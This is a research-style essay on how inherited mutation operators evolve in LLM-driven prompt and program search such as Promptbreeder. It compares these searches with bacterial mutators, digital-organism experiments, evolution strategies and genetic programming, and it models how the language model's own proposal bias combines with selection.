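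The population must also be large enough to register small differences. With only ten copies of each type, a 7% decline and a 10% decline both round to nine copies. Finally, the scores of possible candidates must keep changing, so that there is always something to adapt to. Under these conditions, they argue, selection favours genomes whose descendants score well several generations later, which is also what meta-learning aims for.

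In the first experiment, each genome was a pair of numbers, X and R, and its score was X. A child's X differed from its parent's by a random amount with a typical size of 1.05^R, and R also changed at random. R therefore had no effect on its own genome's score. With many surviving lineages and 1,000 offspring per generation, R still rose steadily and X climbed faster and faster. R showed no clear trend when only the best genome survived, or when selection ignored the scores.

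The result with a single survivor occurred because all 1,000 children had the same parent. The same R had therefore shaped all their scores, and the winner's own new value of R had not yet had any effect. Promptbreeder partly avoids this problem by using a revised mutation-prompt immediately.

The scoring rule in this experiment never changed, which does not fit the last of Frans and Witkowski's conditions, but X had no upper limit. The real requirement is probably that improvement remains possible, and a changing problem is one way to ensure this.

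In the second experiment, each genome had a position on a grid of 256 by 256 points. Small squares on the grid had scores between 0.3 and 1, and everything between them scored zero. The squares' scores were reshuffled every ten generations. Each genome also carried 16 numbers that set how far away its children were likely to land. The population evolved to place many children at the parent's position and others 9 to 10 steps away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. On a new grid where high scores were rare, these genomes did best.

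When the scores stayed fixed, the population evolved to mutate as little as possible. On the new grid, its genomes stayed stuck among the low-scoring squares. This matters for prompt search because the training questions usually stay the same throughout a run. Promptbreeder draws a new random batch for each test, but this only makes the scores noisier and does not change the goal.

In the third experiment, a simulated two-joint robot arm had to reach a target. Each genome was a small neural network with its own mutation settings. After the initial evolution, Frans and Witkowski gave every method a new target and 50 more generations. Scores closer to zero are better.

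| Earlier evolution | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Many lineages, moving target | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Many lineages, fixed target | −5.20 | −5.20 |
| Single survivor, moving target | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| No selection by score | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| None | −2.24 | −9.98 |

The population that had evolved with a moving target had by far the best average, but the best single arm came from starting from scratch. Frans and Witkowski suggest that the evolved genomes had stopped mutating a part of the network that was still slightly wrong. The average is the natural measure of a population's learning ability, but a user who wants one good controller would start from scratch (the last row). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method is robust than that it finds better solutions.

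### A model with two types

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005), a paper on virus evolution, includes a small calculation that shows how the conflict between score and inheritance can play out. It multiplies a type's reproduction rate by the share of its offspring that escape mutation, and calls the result the type's replacement rate. If neither of two types can turn back into the other, the one with the higher replacement rate eventually dominates.

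Suppose type A units score higher and produce 1.0 child each per generation, but their mutation-prompt preserves the quality of only 60% of those children. Type B units score lower and produce 0.8 children each, but their mutation-prompt preserves the quality of 90%. Children inherit their parent's type, and damaged children leave no descendants.

If every generation replaces the one before, the growth rates are:

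A: 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60

B: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The system refills the population each generation, so only the relative growth of A and B matters. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 0.72 / 0.60 = 1.2 per generation. If one of 50 units is B, the ratio starts at 1 to 49, and B reaches half of the population when 1.2^t = 49, which takes about 21 generations.

With parent retention, each type also keeps its existing units, which adds 1 to both rates:

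A: 1 + 0.60 = 1.60

B: 1 + 0.72 = 1.72

When parents are retained, B's relative advantage falls from 20% to 7.5%, and B takes about 54 generations to reach half the population. In the Price equation, a retained parent counts as a descendant identical to itself, which brings the transmission term closer to zero. Retention slows B's spread, but in both versions B wins unless A's mutation-prompt preserves the quality of at least 72% of its children.

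Promptbreeder retains parents, and its runs typically last 20 to 30 generations. At the slower rate, B would make up about 8% of the population after 20 generations and 15% after 30. Without retention, it would make up 44% and 83%. A typical run could therefore end well before B, the more robust type, takes over, even though B has a large inheritance advantage in the model.

The model also assumes that parents of both types survive equally often. If all of A's parents survive but only 80% of B's do, the rates become 1.60 for A and 0.80 + 0.72 = 1.52 for B, so A grows faster. Unequal survival is closer to how Promptbreeder works, because each tournament removes the lower-scoring unit.

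The model can include tournaments by assuming that damaged units always lose to undamaged ones. When A fills the population, about a quarter of the units will then be damaged at any time. A rare B grows in number if it beats an undamaged A in more than 37% of their tournaments. With batches of 100 questions and accuracies around 84%, B can do this if its true accuracy is no more than about 1.7 percentage points below A's. Because selection depends only on who wins, the effect of an accuracy gap depends on how often it changes the winner.

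Even this exaggerates the effect of the inherited mutation-prompt. If the two operators that apply it unchanged preserve quality 60% of the time for A and 90% for B, and the other seven preserve it 75% of the time for both, the overall figures are 72% and 78%. B would have to win about 47% of its tournaments, and could be only about a third of a percentage point less accurate.

Chance also matters in a population of 50. A new type starts as a single unit and can easily disappear in its first few tournaments. By a standard approximation, a type with a 7.5% advantage has about a 14% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 2% for a type with no advantage. Many better mutation-prompts would therefore be lost by chance.

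The model's largest omission is that no child is ever better than its parent, although the search is meant to find better children. Bull and colleagues note the same limitation in the virus models, which treat mutation only as damage. Under this assumption, the ideal operator would copy every prompt unchanged and never discover anything. Some of STOP's improvers came close to this by returning their input unchanged.

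### Robustness, evolvability and quick gains

An inherited operator can spread because it preserves the gains its lineage has already made, helps the lineage improve over many generations, or sometimes produces a large gain at once. Very different mutation-prompts can have these advantages, and the design of the search affects which advantage matters most.

Robustness matters most when mutations are frequent and harmful, and when few improvements remain. Bull and colleagues describe "survival of the flattest", in which a lower-scoring type displaces a higher-scoring one because it suffers less damage from mutation. This may be rare. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, fragile types beat robust ones in every pairing but one, where the fragile type was already close to the mutation rate at which it could no longer maintain itself.

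Keeping parents weakens this pressure, because a failed rewrite no longer destroys the original. It also makes large, risky changes more attractive. Suppose one mutation-prompt changes accuracy by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and another lowers it by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If each child replaces its parent, the second prompt loses 5 points per step on average. If the search keeps the better of parent and child, and the changes are normally distributed, the average gain is about 0.8 points for the first prompt and 2.0 for the second. Keeping parents therefore favours quick gains, and so does assigning credit over only a short window, as in EvoX.

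The benefits of evolvability take longer to appear. For example, a mutation-prompt might divide a long task-prompt into clear sections, which doesn't improve accuracy at first but makes later changes easier. Such a mutation-prompt can spread only if its lineage survives and keeps it until those later changes improve accuracy. This requires long runs, several surviving lineages and a problem that still has room for improvement. Hyper-mutation can interrupt the process by replacing the mutation-prompt too early.

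Evolvable types may be easier to keep once they are common than to establish. Draghi and Wagner (2008) found that less evolvable mutants were much less likely to invade populations of highly evolvable genotypes, and that this dynamic was the main influence on evolvability. This effect is little help in a short run that starts from ordinary instructions, because evolvable instructions must first become common.

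Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, also say that evolvability seems to emerge rarely in evolutionary algorithms, so they selected for it directly. But they define it as the variety of behaviour among a candidate's offspring, and an operator can produce varied offspring without producing better ones.

In theory, a search like Promptbreeder, with retained parents, fixed training questions and 20 to 30 generations, should improve quickly at first and develop some robustness after its scores level off. Long-term evolvability is the least likely of the three to develop. This order fits Altenberg's expectation that innovative code gives way to conservative code.

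### Whether a better operator changes the goal

One could still argue that the objective has not changed. The designer wants the candidate with the best score, and an operator that produces better candidates is a means to that end. If selection favours such operators, the search serves the same goal more efficiently. Promptbreeder also returns the best unit from the whole run rather than a typical member of the final population. In the two-type model, the user would still receive an A, even if B had filled the population by the end of the run.

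This is a good argument when the operator affects only the speed of the search. The three parts of the effective objective can then favour different lineages without much harm, because the user's answer need not come from the lineages that persist and leave descendants.

But the search's possible results depend on which lineages it keeps working on. If B displaces A early in a long run, the record still holds the best A found by then, but every later improvement has to start from B. The search will then return either that old A or a descendant of B, even if further work on A would have produced something better than both.

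## Evidence from organisms and earlier evolutionary algorithms

Organisms inherit the machinery that copies and repairs their DNA, so their mutation rates can evolve along with their other traits. Several evolutionary algorithms that predate language models also gave each candidate its own settings or code for producing offspring. Researchers have studied some of these inherited ways of producing variation over thousands of generations, whereas a Promptbreeder run lasts 20 to 40.

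### Bacteria that mutate faster

In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), 12 asexual populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* have evolved from one ancestral strain in flasks with little food. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that the experiment has run for more than 73,000 generations.

In 1997, Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported that some of the populations had become "mutators", with mutation rates about 100 times the original. In a lecture, Sniegowski (2017) dated the first three cases to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, six populations were mutators, according to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*. In each case, a mutation had damaged a gene that helps repair DNA or break down molecules that harm it.

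A broken repair gene can spread because it does little harm and sometimes shares a genome with a beneficial mutation. The ancestral strain makes about 0.0005 mutations each time it copies its genome. A mutator, which has the broken gene, makes about 0.05, so about 95% of its offspring still have no new mutation, and the harmful mutations slow its growth by only about 1%. But a mutator is also 100 times as likely to produce the next beneficial mutation. Without sex, that mutation stays in the same genome as the broken gene, and the two spread together. This is the hitchhiking described earlier for mutation-prompts.

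The LTEE page calculates the odds of a mutator taking over. New mutators keep arising and dying out, so at any time they might make up 0.05% of a population. If each is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next takeover, mutators produce it about 5% of the time. After 14 takeovers, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Once mutators reach 1% of the population, they have an even chance of producing the next takeover, so they become very hard to displace.

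An operator can spread in this way without making the search faster. Shaver et al. (2002), in *Fitness evolution and the rise of mutator alleles*, studied three populations in which mutators took over and found little evidence that the higher mutation rates had sped up adaptation. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, engineered strains with four different mutation rates, let them evolve for 3,000 generations, and found that high rates can hold back adaptation.

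The favoured mutation rate also changes during a run. In one LTEE population, improvement slowed until the 1% disadvantage of mutating mattered again, and two lineages independently cut their mutation rate by about half. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports a similar reversal in *E. coli* under ethanol stress, with mutation rates falling quickly whenever the researchers stopped raising the ethanol concentration.

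According to *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, hitchhiking requires a lack of gene transfer between organisms and a supply of mutations with large benefits. Promptbreeder only partly meets the first requirement, because its crossover operator can copy a good task-prompt into another unit without copying the accompanying mutation-prompt.

Its mutation-prompts also have a much smaller advantage than a mutator has. On GSM8K, the best one succeeded about twice as often as direct mutation in general. If one unit in a population of 50 had a twofold advantage on every rewrite, its chance of producing the next takeover would be 2/51, or about 4%, compared with 2% for an ordinary unit. A unit that doubles its copies every generation needs five or six generations to fill the population, so a run has time for about seven takeovers at most. Luck therefore has much more influence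 on which mutation-prompt spreads than it does in the bacteria.

### Less fit lineages that win

In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) found a case in which less fit lineages outcompeted fitter ones. They revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) and isolated four clones. Two carried mutations that later took over the population, and the other two belonged to lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers at that point, and would have disappeared within about 350 generations if the gap had stayed the same.

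To test whether the winners had been lucky, the researchers replayed evolution ten times from each clone, for 883 generations. The first successful mutation raised fitness by an average of 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' lines than in the losers', but the winners' lines were still about 4.5% less fit. After several more mutations, they were about 2.1% fitter on average, though some descendants of the losers still beat some descendants of the winners.

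The winners differed from the losers in how much their mutations could help them, not in how fast they mutated. The team sequenced eight genomes after the replays, four from each side, and found that the winners' descendants had gained 16 mutations and the losers' 15. Mutations in the gene *spoT* appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 replay populations and in none of the losers' 20. When the team inserted a *spoT* mutation, it gave a large benefit to a winner and no significant benefit to a loser. An earlier beneficial mutation in the losers had apparently kept them from benefiting from changes to *spoT*.

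In a language-model search, a successful line of descent doesn't prove that its inherited mutation-prompt was good, because a program with a clear structure may be easy to improve whatever instructions the model receives. One way to separate the effect of the program from that of the mutation-prompt would be to swap mutation-prompts between successful and unsuccessful units and continue the search from each combination.

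In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) did produce a better source of variation by selecting whole lineages. They required lineages of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch repeatedly between a form that makes cellulose mats and one that doesn't. Each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded. The experiment had four groups of eight lineages and lasted three years.

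Two groups evolved general mutators, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the original, and a third died out almost entirely at the 48th switch. In the remaining group, mutations became concentrated in a single gene, where a sequence of seven DNA letters had begun to repeat. Repeats cause copying errors, and gaining or losing a repeat could turn the gene off or on, which switched the bacterium between its two forms. The mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold at this site but stayed the same in the rest of the genome. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

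So selection can produce an operator biased towards useful changes, but this experiment provided unusually good conditions for it. Lineages faced the same two demands repeatedly, and the researchers rewarded them for their ability to adapt. All four groups would have died out early if the researchers had not replaced failed lineages. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also gives credit to lineages, but most prompt searches use the same training questions throughout and never require a lineage to adapt to a new demand and then readapt to the old one.

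### Robustness when most copies change

The earlier two-type model predicts that a slower but more robust type can beat a faster one when copying often does damage. Wilke and colleagues tested this "survival of the flattest" in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. The name refers to a fitness landscape, an imaginary map in which height stands for fitness. Where the map is flat, a small change makes little difference to fitness.

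The researchers took 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program gained the advantage as the rate rose. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examines the experiment, attributes this to the robustness that the slower programs had gained by adapting to high mutation rates.

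Robustness can also increase within a single run. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, neural networks copied themselves with frequent errors. Over time, lethal mutations became rarer, and neutral or slightly harmful ones became more common.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that robustness is a component of fitness, alongside copying speed, so the flattest and the fittest should not be treated as opposites. It adds that the fittest type at a high mutation rate may be fittest because it is robust. In a designed search, however, the stated objective usually omits robustness.

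Prompt search resembles the high-mutation case in that almost every child is a rewrite, although keeping parents weakens the pressure for robustness.

### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Bacterial mutation rates rose in half of the populations in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE). *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports that inherited mutation rates in digital organisms settled far below the value that would have helped most in the long run.

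Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. Programs that could compute certain logic functions copied themselves faster. The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per copy. They then let each program inherit its parent's rate, with a 50% chance of a small change at each copy, and started some populations above the best rate and others far below it.

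| Mutation rate | Average final fitness (base-10 logarithm, relative to the ancestor) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best rate | 14.45 |
| Inherited, starting at 10 mutations per copy | 4.61 |
| Inherited, starting at 0.001 mutations per copy | 1.23 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the first two rows differ by a factor of about seven billion. In the populations that started with too high a rate, the rate fell to the best value and then kept falling.

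This happens because mutation does harm sooner than it does good. Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could not improve.

A second experiment showed when this conflict matters. It used a simpler world with ten-instruction programs, in which fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction a program contained. Every 300 generations, the researchers reversed which programs did well, so there was always something to adapt to. In some versions, a program could improve one step at a time, while in others it had to cross a "valley" of poor intermediate programs to reach a better one.

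With no valley or a narrow one, inherited rates settled near the optimum, and the populations did slightly better than with the best fixed rate. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rate fell. This decline reinforces itself, because a population that mutates less takes longer to cross the valley, which gives even lower rates more time to spread.

To test whether the wait was the cause, the team ran contests between a mutation rate of 0.24, the best for one wide valley, and a rate of 0.06. When all programs started on the near side of the valley, the lower rate took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one program with the higher rate started on the far side, the lower rate never took over.

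Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed mutation rate will often beat a self-adjusting one on complex problems. They suggest this is one reason self-adjusting rates had worked on simple test problems but disappointed on harder ones. The result held when they changed the ancestor, the environment, and the size and frequency of changes to the mutation rate.

The bacteria could tolerate a higher mutation rate because they started from a very low one. Even a mutator copies its genome without error about 95% of the time. In the digital world, only about 1% of copies are free of mutations at the best rate, so a lineage that mutates less immediately gains a large advantage.

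### How step sizes adapt without a score

Evolution strategies are algorithms that search for good lists of numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. Each candidate has a list y of n numbers and a step size σ, which sets how far its children tend to land from it. A child first changes the step size it has inherited and then uses the new value to change the list:

σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N(0, 1))

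y′ = y + σ′ · (N₁(0, 1), …, Nₙ(0, 1))

Each N(0, 1) is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant τ controls how quickly step sizes change and is usually 1/√(2n). With 20 numbers, τ is about 0.16, so a step size typically grows or shrinks by about 17% from parent to child.

The evaluator scores only the list y. Good step sizes survive because they tend to produce good lists. Suppose the list has only one number, and the parent is 10 units from the best value. A child with a step size of 2 has about a 16% chance of moving at least 2 units closer, compared with about 0.003% for a child with a step size of 0.5, so the survivors tend to have large step sizes.

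If the parent is only 0.1 units from the best value, a child improves only if it lands within 0.1 units of that value. The chance is about 4% with a step size of 2 and 16% with a step size of 0.5, so the survivors will tend to have smaller step sizes.

Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution Strategies*, warn that self-adaptation works correctly only if the step size changes before the list. Otherwise, the child's score reflects its parent's step size rather than the one the child passes on. Promptbreeder uses the same order when it revises a mutation-prompt and immediately applies the new version.

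Step sizes can shrink too early when the function being minimized has many dips. At the bottom of a shallow dip, most long steps make a candidate worse, while short steps do little harm. Selection therefore favours short steps until they become too short to leave the dip.

*Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2024) analyses how the rule that changes the step size introduces a bias of its own. Under the formula above, a step size is as likely to grow as to shrink, but the increases are larger than the decreases, so its expected value rises by a factor of e^(τ²/2) per generation even without selection. With 20 numbers, the rise is about 1.3%. This bias is usually considered helpful because it lengthens steps where the scores give little guidance.

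However, the upward pull stopped the search from finishing on a test function shaped like a bowl covered in regular dips. With 1,000 parents and 2,000 children per generation, all 100 runs reached a point where the step size stopped shrinking and the solutions stopped improving. When Omeradzic and Beyer replaced the factor exp(τ · N(0, 1)) with 1 + τ · N(0, 1), which has no upward pull, all 100 runs found the best solution. When they packed the dips more closely together, the new rule failed because the step size shrank until the search became trapped in one of them.

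When selection on an operator is weak, the process that rewrites the operator can determine what it becomes, much as wording from Promptbreeder's fixed hyper-mutation prompt ended up in a mutation-prompt. Promptbreeder's evolving temperature is more like a step size, but each change adds or subtracts a small amount, so it lacks the exponential rule's upward bias.

### Why keeping parents can hold the operator back

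Beyer and Schwefel distinguish two ways of choosing the next parents. "Comma" selection chooses only among the new children and discards the parents, even if they were better. "Plus" selection chooses among both parents and children, so a good parent can survive indefinitely.

Plus selection protects the best solution, but it can also preserve a bad step size. The parent in the earlier example, which is 0.1 units from the best value, might have got there by a lucky jump with a step size of 2. A step size of 0.5 would be much better for further progress, but a child with that step size lands further from the best value than its parent about 84% of the time. Plus selection then discards the child along with its better step size, while the parent stays and keeps producing children with step sizes near 2.

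Comma selection discards the parent after one generation and keeps its closest children. Those children are more likely to have small step sizes, and their descendants can soon regain the lost fitness. Users of evolution strategies have mostly preferred comma selection when step sizes must adapt, largely because it worked better in experiments. They can store the best solution separately so that it isn't lost.

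Beyer and Schwefel recommend comma selection, which discards parents, for unbounded spaces of real numbers, and plus selection, which can keep them, for finite, discrete spaces. Prompts and programs are discrete, and a good one may be hard to find again, so language-model systems should not necessarily discard parents. Beyer and Schwefel also noted in 2002 that nobody had satisfactorily shown a practical benefit from controlling the mutation rate in searches over strings of bits, so the case for self-adaptation was already weaker for such searches.

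In a system with an archive, it matters whether a child must beat its parent for its operator to survive. If a system combined inherited operators with GEPA's rule, under which a new prompt must outscore its parent on three questions, it would discard many good operators because their first rewrites were unlucky. Promptbreeder avoids the worst of this problem because it keeps a revised mutation-prompt in the population at least until its first tournament.

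An old parent can also dominate an archive by being selected repeatedly. The hyperagents' selection rule limits this by favouring programs with fewer children, so newer modifiers are also used while the old program stays available. If an archive stores a noisy score and never measures it again, a lucky result can keep an operator in use for the whole run. Promptbreeder instead retests its units in every tournament.

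A system avoids all of these difficulties if it keeps solutions and operators separate. EvoX keeps its whole population of programs when it replaces a search strategy, so it can keep its best solution even after discarding the strategy that produced it.

### Operators in genetic programming

Nordin and Banzhaf's formula for effective fitness explains why evolved programs tend to fill up with padding, or code that does nothing. With the same chances of crossover and damage as in the earlier example, a program without padding has an effective fitness of 0.44 times its score. If nine-tenths of its code is padding, its effective fitness is about 0.94 times its score.

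Programs can therefore keep growing after their scores have stopped improving. The pressure to add padding is strongest at that stage, because few better programs are left to outcompete the well-protected ones. But padding protects programs by making crossover ineffective. When nine-tenths of the code is padding, most swaps don't affect what the program does, so the search tries very few new ideas.

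Other researchers evolved the operators themselves. Astro Teller co-evolved programs and recombination operators in the 1990s, before Edmonds's Meta-Genetic Programming. Edmonds kept the operators in a separate population, which avoids hitchhiking.

Lee Spector's "autoconstructive" systems from the early 2000s took the opposite approach by having each program contain the code that builds its own children. The solution and the operator are therefore parts of one text, as they are in a hyperagent. Exact copying is the safest way for such a program to reproduce, so Spector's early system, Pushpop, prohibited it. Without such a rule, selection can favour an operator that does nothing, as it did in some STOP runs.

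### Blind mutation and informed rewriting

Mutations in bacteria and random steps in an evolution strategy are blind, meaning that a change is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Beyer and Schwefel make this a design principle, under which selection should use the scores and variation should be unbiased. A language model breaks this principle because it reads the candidate and proposes a change meant to improve it.

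Padding grows largely because it protects programs from crossover, which cuts at random and often hits code that does nothing. A model that can recognize the active code can edit it directly, despite the padding. But a prompt's wording is part of the request for a rewrite, so an instruction that happened to discourage changes could survive more often for that reason alone.

The width of a valley also depends on the operator. Fixing the five bugs in Lehman and colleagues' repair test meant crossing a wide valley by random mutation, but a language model could do it in a single step. Given Clune and colleagues' results, narrower valleys should make it easier for selection to find a good operator. But the model narrows a valley only where it can produce the right combination of changes, and a search for something truly new may have to pass through poor candidates that the model is unlikely to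 propose.

Hitchhiking can occur whether or not mutation is blind, because it requires only that a system copy the operator and the solution together. The conflict between early losses and later benefits also remains whenever large rewrites usually fail. In Promptbreeder's GSM8K run, 88% of direct mutations failed to improve the task-prompt. In such cases, a mutation-prompt for light rewording has the same kind of short-term advantage as a low mutation rate, although keeping the parents reduces this advantage.

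The best mutation rate depends heavily on the length of the run. In Clune and colleagues' main experiment, the lowest mutation rate gave the best results before generation 50, and the best long-term rate took the lead only at about generation 230. A language model can change much more in one generation than random mutation can, so these generation counts don't apply directly to prompt search. But a prompt search that stops after 20 to 40 generations may well end while operators that make small changes still look best.

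## How the language model's own preferences steer the search

A random step in an evolution strategy is as likely to increase a number as to decrease it, but a language model rewriting a program or a prompt produces some versions much more often than others, whatever their scores. This proposal bias affects the search along with selection, because selection can only choose among the candidates that the model writes.

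### Mutation without selection

The bias is easiest to see without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model rewrite a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, regardless of quality. The programs guide an agent around a grid, using a few actions such as turning left, tests for features such as walls and hazards, and IF and WHILE statements. At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and a one-line instruction to change the program. If the result broke the rules, the model tried again.

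The researchers counted how many different programs and how many different "skeletons" each chain visited. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but ignores the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the left, turn right, otherwise turn left".

The main experiment ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. The team also ran 150 chains with a standard genetic programming operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code. These random chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons each, while the median language-model chain visited only about 10 skeletons. 87% of the language-model chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93% of their rewrites returned to a skeleton the chain had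 already visited.

They then chose four of the instructions and ran each one 30 times from the same program:

| Instruction | Average number of programs | Average number of skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
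| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Under the last three instructions, chains found most of their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps and then repeated short cycles, often between two programs. Some chains stayed in one small region for dozens of steps, then jumped to another and got stuck there.

Part of the gap between the model and the random operator arises because many of the 50 instructions specified a small change, whereas the random operator sometimes replaces most of the program. Program length also matters, because a longer program has more details to swap. Across the 50 instructions, the median chain visited 37 programs from the smallest starting program and 150 from the largest. But the median number of skeletons rose only from 7 to 9, so almost all the extra variety was in the details.

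The effect of the wording was stable across repeated runs but hard to predict. Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each led to four programs from the smallest start, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful" changes led to 41. Of two others that explicitly asked for a change of structure, one led to 28 programs and the other to 124. These results partly favor evolving the mutation prompts, because the wording makes a large, repeatable difference that selection can act on, and a designer could not easily have picked the best wording by reading the options.

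The choice of model also mattered. In a smaller experiment with seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The team tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. The team ran each combination of model and instruction only once, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

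These counts measure variety in the text, not usefulness. Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, so a chain that keeps producing new structures may be producing worse and worse ones. The small programming language they used is also rare in training data compared with languages like Python. They leave open whether selection would push the model out of these cycles. Pelleriti and colleagues found reintroduced lines in real program searches, which suggests that selection does not completely prevent them.

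Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, found a similar pattern in a word game. If A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, the letters of "attitude" add up to 100. Each model received a word with this sum and had to reply with another. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". "Attitude" is a stock example in motivational talks that use this letter sum, so it probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

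### A formula for bias and selection together

A result from population genetics shows how such a bias combines with selection under ideal conditions. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) showed that some models of evolution obey the same mathematics as a physical system that reaches equilibrium at a fixed temperature. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) extended this result to a wider class of models and allowed for mutation that favours some types over others.

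Imagine a search that holds one candidate at a time. The model proposes a rewrite, which either replaces the current candidate or disappears. In the long run, the share of time that the search spends on candidate x is proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(β · f(x))

Here f(x) is the score, or in the biological version, the logarithm of fitness. β measures how strongly selection responds to differences in score. In biology it grows with population size, because chance matters less in a large population. π₀(x) is the share of time the search would spend on x without selection, which chains like those of Gurkan and colleagues estimate.

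The formula follows from comparing two candidates, x and y. Without selection, the model is π₀(y) / π₀(x) times as likely to turn x into y as y into x. Selection multiplies this ratio by exp(β · (f(y) − f(x))). The product is the ratio of y's long-run share to x's.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β shows which candidate the search holds most often. It is the one with the largest value of

f(x) + (1/β) · log π₀(x)

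The search therefore acts as if it were maximizing the score plus a bonus for texts that the model tends to write. The bonus hardly matters when β is large but can outweigh the score when β is small.

Suppose there are only two prompts, one scoring 0.80 and the other 0.75, and the model writes the worse one nine times out of ten. If selection weights each prompt by exp(β × score) with β = 20, it favors the better prompt by a factor of exp(20 × 0.05) ≈ 2.7. This is smaller than the model's 9-to-1 bias toward the worse prompt, so the search holds the worse prompt 9 / (9 + 2.7) ≈ 77% of the time.

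Following the search step by step gives the same figure. If the search always accepts an improvement and, at this β, accepts the drop from 0.80 to 0.75 about 37% of the time, it leaves the better prompt with probability 0.9 × 0.37 ≈ 33% per step. It leaves the worse prompt with a probability of only 10% per step, because the model rarely writes the better one. The search spends equal time on the two prompts when exp(0.05β) = 9, which gives β ≈ 44.

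A noisy evaluator lowers β. If two prompts with true accuracies of 80% and 75% each answer 100 random questions, as in a Promptbreeder tournament, the better one wins about 80% of the time, four times as often as it loses. If such contests decided whether each rewrite replaced its parent, β would be about 28 and the search would hold the worse prompt 69% of the time. With about 230 questions, the better prompt would win nine times as often as it lost, just enough to cancel the model's bias toward the worse prompt. A designer can therefore reduce the influence of the model's preferences by measuring scores more precisely, without changing the model or the instructions.

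With more than two candidates, the number at each level of quality also matters. Manhart and colleagues point out that there are usually few types near the top of the scale and many further down. A search with weak selection can therefore spend most of its time among mediocre prompts, even without a preference for any particular bad one.

### Where real searches depart from the formula

The formula requires mutation to be reversible, meaning that without selection there is no net flow around any loop of candidates. If a model tended to turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, but rarely the reverse, no single function π₀ could describe both its preferences and its moves. Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, show more generally that a map of fitness values alone cannot account for every force in evolution.

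Song and colleagues tested reversibility. In GPT-5 Nano's word game, they found 140 sets of three words for which they could compare the probabilities of going around the loop in each direction, and these matched within the measurement error. They also studied a more complicated agent that proposed formulas to fit data, using 50,228 recorded steps. Their estimates of how strongly the agent favoured each formula had a correlation of 0.92 with the balance of moves between pairs of formulas.

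These results are encouraging, but the loop test needs moves in both directions, so it leaves out changes that the model makes only one way. In the second study, the researchers estimated the preferences from the same steps that the preferences were meant to explain, which makes some agreement likely. The agent's preference for a formula also did not necessarily mean that the formula fit the data better.

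Other assumptions of the formula clearly fail. It assumes that the population holds one type at a time and that mutations are rare, but Promptbreeder holds 50 units at once and overwrites up to half of them each generation. In many systems, the request to the model also includes other candidates, ancestors or notes, so the next proposal depends on more than the current candidate. The formula also describes long-run behavior, but chains that visit fewer than two skeletons in 300 steps are still close to where they began. A search of 20 to 40 generations may therefore reflect its starting prompts as much as the model's preferences.

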